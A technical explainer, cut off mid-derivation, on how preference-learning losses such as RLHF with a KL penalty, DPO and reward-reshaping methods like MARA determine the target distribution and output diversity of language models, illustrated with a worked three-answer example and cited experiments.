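# How the choice of preference-learning loss shapes the distribution a language model converges to

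## Language models, preference pairs and the distribution a loss aims at

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and then minimise a loss, a formula that turns the model's behaviour on the data into a single number. Several losses are in common use, and most can take the same comparisons as input.

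Two teams that start from the same model and the same comparisons but choose different losses may end up with models that behave differently. One model may give nearly the same answer every time it receives a given prompt, while the other's answers vary. Part of the reason is mathematical and holds before any training. Each loss has its own best possible set of probabilities over answers, and some of these sets put far more weight on a few answers than others do.

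Accuracy is a poor guide to the variety of a model's output. A model that gives one correct answer every time scores the same as a model that spreads its output over ten correct answers. The choice of loss can therefore look unimportant to a developer who measures only accuracy. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares twenty variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular loss that trains the model on the comparisons directly, and finds none significantly more accurate than the original. It puts the effect of the loss function at about one percentage point, compared with roughly ten for the broader type of training and fifty for model size.

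### A distribution over whole answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formulation: the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens,

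π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

For a fixed prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. If an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.5 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.3. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training cannot make one answer more likely without making others less likely.

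Preference training starts from a model called the reference model, written π_ref. Developers have usually already trained it to follow instructions, and most methods keep the new model fairly close to it.

### Preference pairs

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) breaks the collection of comparisons into four parts: a distribution of prompts, two competing models that each supply an answer, and a preference classifier that produces the label. The competitors are often the same model used twice. The classifier is the probability that a judge picks one answer over the other. Developers choose the prompts and the competitors, but they don't directly control the classifier, which depends on who the judges are and the setting in which they work.

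A judge typically sees two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. The researchers then reduced each mark to a binary label before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Other datasets start from ratings of single answers. UltraFeedback, for example, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can label the data by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Language models also act as judges, although the mix of human and machine labels behind the latest commercial models is not public.

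Lambert also points out that the winning answer is only better than the alternative it was compared with, and that both may be wrong.

A preference label also does not show how often a good model should give each answer. Suppose judges prefer answer C to answer B two times in three. A developer might conclude that the model should always give C, or that it should give C about twice as often as B to match the split among the judges. The comparisons are compatible with both policies, and a developer who picks a loss in effect picks between them, knowingly or not.

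### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods assume that a single score per answer lies behind the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model each answer has a strength greater than zero, and the probability that one answer beats another is its share of their combined strength. With strength written as exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, this becomes

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

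Only the difference between rewards counts. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing.

To estimate the rewards, developers commonly modify a language model to output a single number and train it on the comparisons. The loss for each pair is the negative log of the probability the formula assigns to the judge's choice. If judges prefer C to B two thirds of the time, the average loss is lowest when the formula also gives C a probability of two thirds, which requires C's reward to exceed B's by ln 2, or about 0.69. With enough data, the fitted rewards reproduce the proportions in which judges choose, provided that the Bradley–Terry assumption is true.

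This is a strong assumption. In Zhang and Ranganath's example with three answers, if the first beats the second with probability 0.6 and the second beats the third with probability 0.7, the first must beat the third with probability of about 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or 3.5 wins for every loss). Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. A group of people can even prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, in which case no set of scores fits. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well.

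### A three-answer example

In this example, a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges exactly, with strengths of 1, 2 and 4 respectively. The reference model gives its highest probability to A, the answer that judges like least. An answer compared with itself counts as half a win.

| Answer | Reference probability | Strength exp(r) | Reward r | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Average win probability w |
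|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.69 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 1.39 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.70 |

The last column is the chance that an answer beats one drawn at random from the reference model. For C this is 0.5 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.70. The chance depends on the opponent, so against a model that always gave C, C's average win probability would fall to 0.50 and A's to 0.20.

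A model's win rate is the mean of w over the answers it gives, weighted by how often it gives them. The reference model, like any model compared with itself, has a win rate of 0.50. Swapping the probabilities of A and C, so that the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, would raise the win rate to about 0.59.

Zhang and Ranganath require that a measure rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's answer, and that it weight prompts, answers and opponents by how often each occurs. They prove that only win rate does both, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. This is a good reason to measure quality by win rate, but win rate does not account for variety. In the example, a model that always gave C would score 0.70, more than any mixture of the three answers, so variety needs a separate measure.

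### The loss, its target and the trained model

A simpler problem shows how the best answer for the same data can depend on the loss. Suppose someone must summarise the numbers 1, 2 and 9 by one number. The mean, 4, minimises the average squared error, while the median, 2, minimises the average absolute error. Both answers are correct for their own loss. Someone minimising the squared error might still miss the optimum by stopping the search early and report 3.8 instead of 4.

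Preference learning has the same structure, with a distribution in place of a number:

- The loss is the formula that developers minimise.
- The target distribution, written π*, is the set of probabilities over answers that would make the loss as good as it can be, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model.
- The trained model is whatever the training run produces.

Different losses can share a target, as Zhang and Ranganath point out for DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward and then trains the model to score highly on it. The trained model can also miss the target, either because optimization stops too early or because no setting of the network's parameters reproduces it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a case of the second kind. So if a trained model repeats itself, that alone is not evidence about the target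 of its loss.

To state how far one distribution is from another, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers. The order matters. Let P be a fixed distribution, such as a target or the reference model, and let Q be the model in training.

Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages over answers drawn from P, so it is large when Q gives almost no probability to answers that are common under P. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over answers drawn from Q, so it is large when answers that are common under Q are rare under P.

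Suppose P is the reference model from the example and Q is a model that always answers A. The reverse KL is ln 2, about 0.69, which is modest because A is an ordinary answer for the reference model. The forward KL is infinite because Q never gives B or C. This is why textbooks describe forward KL as "mass covering" and reverse KL as "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that ordinary next-token training is equivalent to minimising the forward KL between the distribution of the training data and the model.

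The textbook labels for the two directions of KL divergence can mislead in preference learning. If Q can match P exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the direction does not affect the optimum. Many preference losses also use KL divergence to penalize departure from the reference model, rather than to measure distance to a target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the usual intuition does not necessarily carry over to this setting. The direction of the penalty determines the family of possible targets, but how many good answers the target covers depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. Knowing only that a method uses reverse KL is therefore not enough to predict how varied its output will be.

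### Measuring sharpness

A distribution is sharp when it puts most of its probability on a few answers. A convenient measure of sharpness is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt are the same answer. It equals the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which for the reference model in the example is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

The effective number of answers is the inverse of the collision probability, here 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain it as the number of equally likely choices that would give the same collision probability. Three equally likely answers give 3, and a model that always gives the same answer gives 1. The measure ignores which answer has which probability. The model that swapped the probabilities of A and C therefore has the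 same 2.6 effective answers as the reference model but a higher win rate, which shows that quality can improve without reducing variety.

Two long answers almost never match word for word, so for essays or programs Skobelev and colleagues replace the exact match with a similarity score between 0 and 1, averaged over pairs of samples. They also relate sharpness to KL divergence, proving that the collision probabilities of two distributions p and q differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖q). If a model is within 0.01 of a distribution in forward KL, their collision probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.1.

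"Mode collapse", the usual name for repetitive output, means little without a comparison. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it is meant to represent, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the population. They tested four instruction-tuned models before any further training. On survey questions, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they were collapsed relative to human respondents. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers.

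Sampling temperature also changes variety, but it does so by reshaping a finished model's probabilities during sampling, whereas the loss determines what those probabilities are. A temperature of t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and then rescales the results. If A, B and C are single tokens, a temperature of 2 turns the reference probabilities into roughly 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. This gives 2.9 effective answers, but A is still the most likely, and no positive temperature would make C more likely than A. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar limit in a real model. A temperature of about 1.9 raised the model's entropy, another measure of spread, to that of its training data, but more of the resulting text fell outside the range of that data.

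## Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Once developers have fitted a reward r to the preference pairs, the second stage of RLHF is to train the model to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average E runs over the answers y that the model π produces for a given prompt. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength.

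Without the penalty, the best model in the three-answer example always answers C, because C has the highest reward, 1.39, and any probability on A or B lowers the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from problems caused by a faulty reward or poor search. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer, the reward-maximising model would put all its probability on the best answer, or on several answers if they tied.

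### Deriving the target

Writing out the KL divergence brings both terms under one average:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Training code often applies the penalty in this form, subtracting β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled answer. Taking out the factor −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the last two terms combine into one:

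J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))).

The expression under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), corrects this and defines

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z·π*(y) into the previous line leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the target, the only distribution that maximises the objective. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the tilt.

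In the example with β = 1, Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, and the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. The target's score is ln 1.9, or 0.64, which is the maximum. The reference model has no penalty and scores 0.49. A model that always answers C has a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, so it scores −0.22. These two models score 0.16 and 0.86 below the maximum, and these gaps are exactly their reverse KL divergences from the target. At the target, every answer has the same reward after its penalty, 0.64, so shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing.

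GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of the reverse KL divergence to π*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore fits the model to π* by reducing this divergence. The penalty itself uses a different divergence, which measures the distance to the reference model.

### The target as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the tilt as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. The tilt is a probability only if rewards don't exceed zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward to ensure this leaves the target unchanged.

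Subtracting ln 4 from the rewards in the example makes the tilts for A, B and C at β = 1 equal to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If we draw answers from the reference model and keep A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/2 and C every time, the kept answers follow the target distribution exactly. At β = 0.5 each answer has to pass this random test twice to be kept, and at β = 0.1 ten times. B passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and A about once in a million.

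Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it, which also separates failures in one from failures in the other. They also use this view to argue against treating the problem as reinforcement learning. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well, and conclude that the divergence is responsible for the good results. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

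The result interested alignment researchers because it suggested that a model after RLHF might behave like the original model conditioned on some evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses this possibility cautiously. The equivalence describes the distribution that training converges to, and in practice an explicit penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance.

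### The log-odds of two answers

Dividing the target probability of one answer by that of another cancels Z. Taking logarithms gives

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

The formula uses only two answers at a time, so it works for real language models, where Z can't be computed because there are too many possible answers to list. With a Bradley–Terry reward and β = 1, the target odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the judges' preference odds. The reference model's odds of C against A are 2 to 5 and the judges prefer C to A by 4 to 1, so the target odds are 8 to 5.

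The table shows the target in the example as the penalty weakens. The win rate is against the reference model.

| β | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (infinite β) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

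At β = 1 the target is more varied than the reference model, so a tilt does not have to sharpen a distribution. The reference model gives A the highest probability, but the judges prefer C. A moderate tilt brings the probabilities of A and C closer together, and a stronger one pushes C far ahead. If the reference model instead gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its ranking would already match the judges'. It would still have 2.6 effective answers, but the target at β = 1 would be 0.07, 0.21 and 0.71, with only 1.8. A developer therefore can't tell from β alone whether the target is more or less varied than the reference model.

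Setting the log-odds to zero gives the value of β at which two answers become equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

For A and C, the switch comes at a β of about 1.5. Above that value the target gives more probability to A, which is more likely under the reference model, and below it to C, which has the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where they could adjust each output's probability directly. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, while a better but rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch between them at a β of about 0.132. In the simulation, the trained distribution switched from the first output to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

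### Weak penalties and small reward gaps

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their target probabilities is exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). The ratio therefore grows exponentially with the reward gap, including any part of the gap that comes from error in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. The higher-reward answer is then e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

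The target distribution depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Multiplying both by ten gives the same target, so a β of 0.01 in one project may be a stronger penalty than a β of 0.1 in another.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, state a general version for models trained on problems with checkable answers. They group a model's attempts at a problem into strategies, which are sets of attempts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. The target puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the runner-up, divided by β, exceeds a finite threshold. By the log-odds formula, a gap of about 6β guarantees the best answer at least 99% of the target if its reference probability is 0.2, and about 18β is enough if its reference probability is one in a million. The required gap grows only with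 the logarithm of the answer's rarity, so a weak penalty gives little protection against concentration.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for π* to reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The disagreement is about the meaning of collapse. The paper proves that the target gives some probability to every answer that has some probability under the reference model. This holds in the example at β = 0.1, where A keeps a probability of about one in 420,000. But a user who asked the same question a thousand times would almost certainly never see A and would see B once or twice. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone concerned with the variety of actual output.

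An entropy bonus, which rewards a model directly for spreading out its answers, does not remove the exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the target for an objective that has both a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength η:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The bonus flattens the reference model and weakens the tilt. With the bonus alone, the reference model drops out and the target depends only on reward. In the example with η = 1, that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, or 2.3 effective answers. A KL penalty of the same strength leaves 2.9, because this reference model happens to pull against the reward. The entropy-only target does have one notable property, which is that it gives C twice as often as B, matching the judges' split. Weaker regularisation exaggerates such splits, and researchers call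 the extreme case, where minority preferences all but vanish, preference collapse.

### Equally good answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every incorrect one a reward of 0. The reward difference between two correct answers is then zero, and the log-odds formula reduces to

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂).

When two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities in the target does not depend on β. Suppose B and C are both correct and A is wrong. The reference model produces B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, and so does the target at every β. Weakening the penalty moves A's probability toward 0 and those of B and C toward 0.6 and 0.4. This mild preference for B does little harm, but if the reference model produced one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, the target would preserve that ratio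 too, and the rarer solution would almost never appear.

Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, though it lets the model move further from the reference model. Better exploration doesn't help either, since the objective gives the rare answer no advantage once training finds it. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with a forward KL one also leaves the ratio of the two answers' probabilities unchanged. The conference version of their work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), traces the loss of diversity to the objective itself, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

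Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with maintaining the diversity of the original model. The formula they relied on supports that claim when β is large relative to the reward gaps, but the penalties now in use are often far too weak to meet that condition.

### Changing the reward to change the target

Since the formula links reward and target exactly, a developer can also work backwards and choose rewards that produce a more varied target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which works as follows on each batch of sampled answers:

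1. Choose a threshold τ, and treat every answer with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Among the good answers, pick as anchor the one with the highest reference probability. Call it z.
3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged.

The added term is larger for answers that the reference model rarely gives, which cancels the effect of their lower probability under that model. With the new reward in the formula for π*, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β) for every good answer y, so all good answers are equally likely in the target. For example, if B and C are both correct with a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, MARA raises C's reward to just 1.04, and the target gives each answer half of the probability.

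When rewards vary, choosing the threshold means deciding which differences to ignore. In the original example, a threshold that admits B and C makes B the anchor. At β = 0.1, the target changes from 99.85% C to an almost even split between B and C, and the effective number of answers rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The win rate against the reference model falls from 0.70 to 0.62 because the new target no longer favours C over B. When all the good answers are equally good, the added variety does not lower the win rate.

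GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a task with two correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded any valid response. With ordinary KL penalties at several strengths, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number. With MARA, many runs learned the required format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. Some of the collapse in the ordinary runs must have come from the training process, so they don't cleanly confirm the theory. Most of them settled on 1, the more likely number under the starting model, but the target only preserves the starting ratio and does not push it to an extreme. A run that gives only 2 has reversed that ratio.

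A second experiment used open-ended chat, where a reward model scores the answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The test reward in the table comes from a reward model not used in training. Answers count as distinct if they differ in substance, and semantic diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of their meaning.

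| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA raised the test reward while barely lowering the training reward. The evidence that it increased variety is weaker. The reverse KL version's count of distinct answers is only about one standard error (roughly 0.25) above RLOO's, and its semantic diversity is the lowest of the five models. The forward KL version did better, although the proof that the target distribution is even applies to the reverse KL penalty.

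The third test was in drug discovery, where a chemical language model writes molecules as strings of text. Researchers want many different good molecules from a limited number of expensive evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, and allowed 10,000 evaluations per run. On one task, the average number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 (about 4%), and the number scoring at least 0.85 rose from 1,614 to 1,796 (about 11%). On a second task, with stricter rules about how chemists could make the molecules, the counts rose from 5,433 to 5,635 (about 4%) and from 1,098 to 1,235 (about 12%).

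These chemistry figures come from one setting of sigma, the parameter that scales the reward in REINVENT. When the researchers doubled sigma, REINVENT without MARA found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. When they doubled it again, REINVENT with MARA found more in all four. MARA also didn't consistently produce molecules that differed more in structure. The experiments support MARA as a change that often helps and adds little computation, but the improvements are much smaller than the theoretical contrast between one answer and many suggests.

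*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another change to the reward, dividing it by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. Rare outcomes then receive higher rewards, with the aim that the model produces each outcome in proportion to its original reward. A KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the model stays to the reference. The approach suits rewards of 0 and 1, for which proportional output means an even split among correct answers. It is harder to apply to Bradley–Terry rewards because they have no natural zero. In the example, rewards of 0, 0.69 and 1.39 would give B and C in the ratio 1 to 2, but adding ten to every reward, which leaves the preferences unchanged, would make all three answers nearly equally likely.

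### Answers missing from the reference model

The target multiplies the reference probability by the tilt, so an answer with a reference probability of zero has a target probability of zero, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, so in practice a low reference probability raises the reward an answer needs rather than ruling it out. Suppose the example had a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of one in a million. To be as likely as C in the target, D would need a reward higher than C's by β ln(200,000), or about 12.2β. At β = 1, judges would have to prefer D to C by 200,000 to 1. At β = 0.1, a preference of about 3.4 to 1 is enough. But a penalty that weak also concentrates the target on the top one or two answers, as the table of targets shows, so a developer who relies on a small β to recover rare good answers loses variety among the common ones.

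Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, apply this point to a common way of building small models. Developers often distil a large model by training a small one on its output, then run preference training on the small model. Distillation tends to preserve frequent behaviour and lose rare behaviour. Because the small model then becomes the reference, the penalty works against recovering what it has lost. Cha and Cho also describe an obstacle that does not involve the target, which is that training has few chances to reward an answer the model hardly ever produces. They recommend doing the preference training on the larger model and distilling afterwards.

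A simulation compared preference training before distillation with preference training after it. The true distribution had eight clusters of points, and the reward favoured one of them. The broader reference model had six clusters, and the distilled one had three or four. Over 20 runs per setting, preference training before distillation gave higher rewards and a better match to the rewarded cluster in nearly all settings, with both RLHF-style training and DPO. Distilling first still did worse with more training steps. Before any preference training, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many samples with near-maximum reward as the three-cluster one.

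The researchers repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The broad reference model had 360 million parameters and the distilled one 135 million, and both orders ended with a 135-million-parameter model. Doing preference training first again produced higher rewards, but with DPO, distilling first gave slightly better coverage of the original distribution. Cha and Cho acknowledge that the models were small, that the reward was free of noise and that every text began from the same one-word prompt, "The". The broader reference model was also the larger one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of coverage and size. Regardless of model size, the formula for the target implies that an answer whose reference probability is ten times lower needs 2.3β more reward to be equally likely.

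## Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) merges the two stages of RLHF into one. It uses the formula for RLHF's target in reverse to work out the reward for which the current model would be the target, and adjusts the model until this reward explains the judges' choices.

### Deriving the loss

The RLHF target is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

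r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term would require a sum over all possible answers, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, π, in place of π* and minimise the negative log of the probability that this formula assigns to the judges' choices. If y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser, the DPO loss is

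L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))],

where the average runs over the recorded comparisons. Researchers call β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the implicit reward of an answer.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, training starts at the reference model, where every implicit reward is zero and the formula gives both answers in a pair an even chance. At the RLHF target, the probability of C has risen from 0.20 to 0.42 and that of A has fallen from 0.50 to 0.26, so their implicit rewards are 0.74 and −0.64. The gap is 1.39, or ln 4, so the formula gives C an 80% chance of beating A, which is the judges' true rate.

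In the gradient, each comparison raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight equal to β times the probability that the formula gives to the wrong outcome. The weight is β/2 at the start and β/100 once the formula gives the winner a 99% chance. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. The weighting also explains why training on mixed labels settles at a finite gap. When the formula gives C an 80% chance against A, the 80% of comparisons that C wins widen the gap with a weight of 0.2β, and the 20% that A wins narrow it with a weight of 0.8β. Both products are 0.16β, so the two effects cancel.

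### When the optimum equals the RLHF target

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses nothing. Apart from a constant for each prompt, which makes no difference, every reward is the implicit reward of some model. With a fully flexible model, the minimum of the DPO loss is therefore the RLHF target, provided that three conditions hold:

- The Bradley–Terry model describes the judges.
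- The comparisons link every answer that the reference model can produce, either directly or through a chain of other answers.
- The recorded proportions of wins equal the true preference probabilities.

The first condition matters equally for both methods. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times out of three. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards under either method are all equal, and the optimum is the reference model. If one pair is more common, the fitted rewards and the optimum both change. The other two conditions cause more trouble for DPO.

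### One-sided labels

Suppose ten judges compare A with C and all choose C. If the true rate of choosing C is 0.8, this happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Because no judge chose A, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of C's probability to A's under the model grows, and it approaches its minimum only as that ratio goes to infinity.

This is true for every β. The penalty strength β only sets how far the ratio must move to reach a given loss, and a weaker penalty requires a larger move. For the formula to give C a 99% chance, the ratio of C to A must rise by a factor of 99 at β = 1 and about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1.

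Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove the result for a whole dataset, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each answer. They note that β can slow convergence to the degenerate solution but can't prevent it. Their assumptions are more realistic than they look, since many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every pair one-sided. In the example, a single comparison of A with C has a one in five chance of favouring A, and C, the best answer, would then have zero probability at the optimum.

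A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so thousands of similar comparisons with mixed outcomes can act a little like repeated labels on one pair. Developers also usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. The infinite ratio is therefore a theoretical limit, and trained models should not be expected to reach it. But Fisch and colleagues point out that language models have far more parameters than there are comparisons, so a model can in principle fit each label separately.

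One-sided labels also push the rewards in RLHF towards infinity if developers train the reward model to convergence. In practice they stop earlier or regularise it, which keeps the rewards finite, so every answer keeps some probability in the target distribution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises an argument by Azar and colleagues that DPO removes this safeguard along with the reward model. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, whose squared loss is smallest at a finite gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. Fisch and colleagues instead fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model until differences in its implicit reward match differences in the fitted reward. This needs no sampling during training.

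### Answers that nobody compared

Now suppose the labels are perfect but the judges compare only A and C. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between C and A is ln 4. The reference odds of C against A are 0.4, so the optimum fixes the ratio of C's probability to A's at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, but it does not constrain B's probability. Every model in the table has the lowest possible loss, 0.50.

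| A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The second row is the RLHF target. In the last row, C's probability is 97% below its reference value, even though C is the winner in most of the data. The win rate hardly changes from row to row because B is a decent answer. If B were gibberish that lost every comparison, the model in the last row would nearly always lose, but its DPO loss would be the same.

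Which of these models a training run reaches depends on the path it takes. A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities. If training could adjust each answer's logit separately, comparisons of A with C would raise C's logit, lower A's by the same amount and leave B's unchanged. A run that started from the reference model would then end at the RLHF target, but only because B's reward is exactly halfway between those of A and C. If B's reward were as low as A's, the run would end at the same point, but the RLHF target would be different.

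Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser leaves the loss unchanged. To find the cause, they rewrite the DPO loss as a sum of two terms with the same total gradient. The first is

−β E[s(y) log π(y)],

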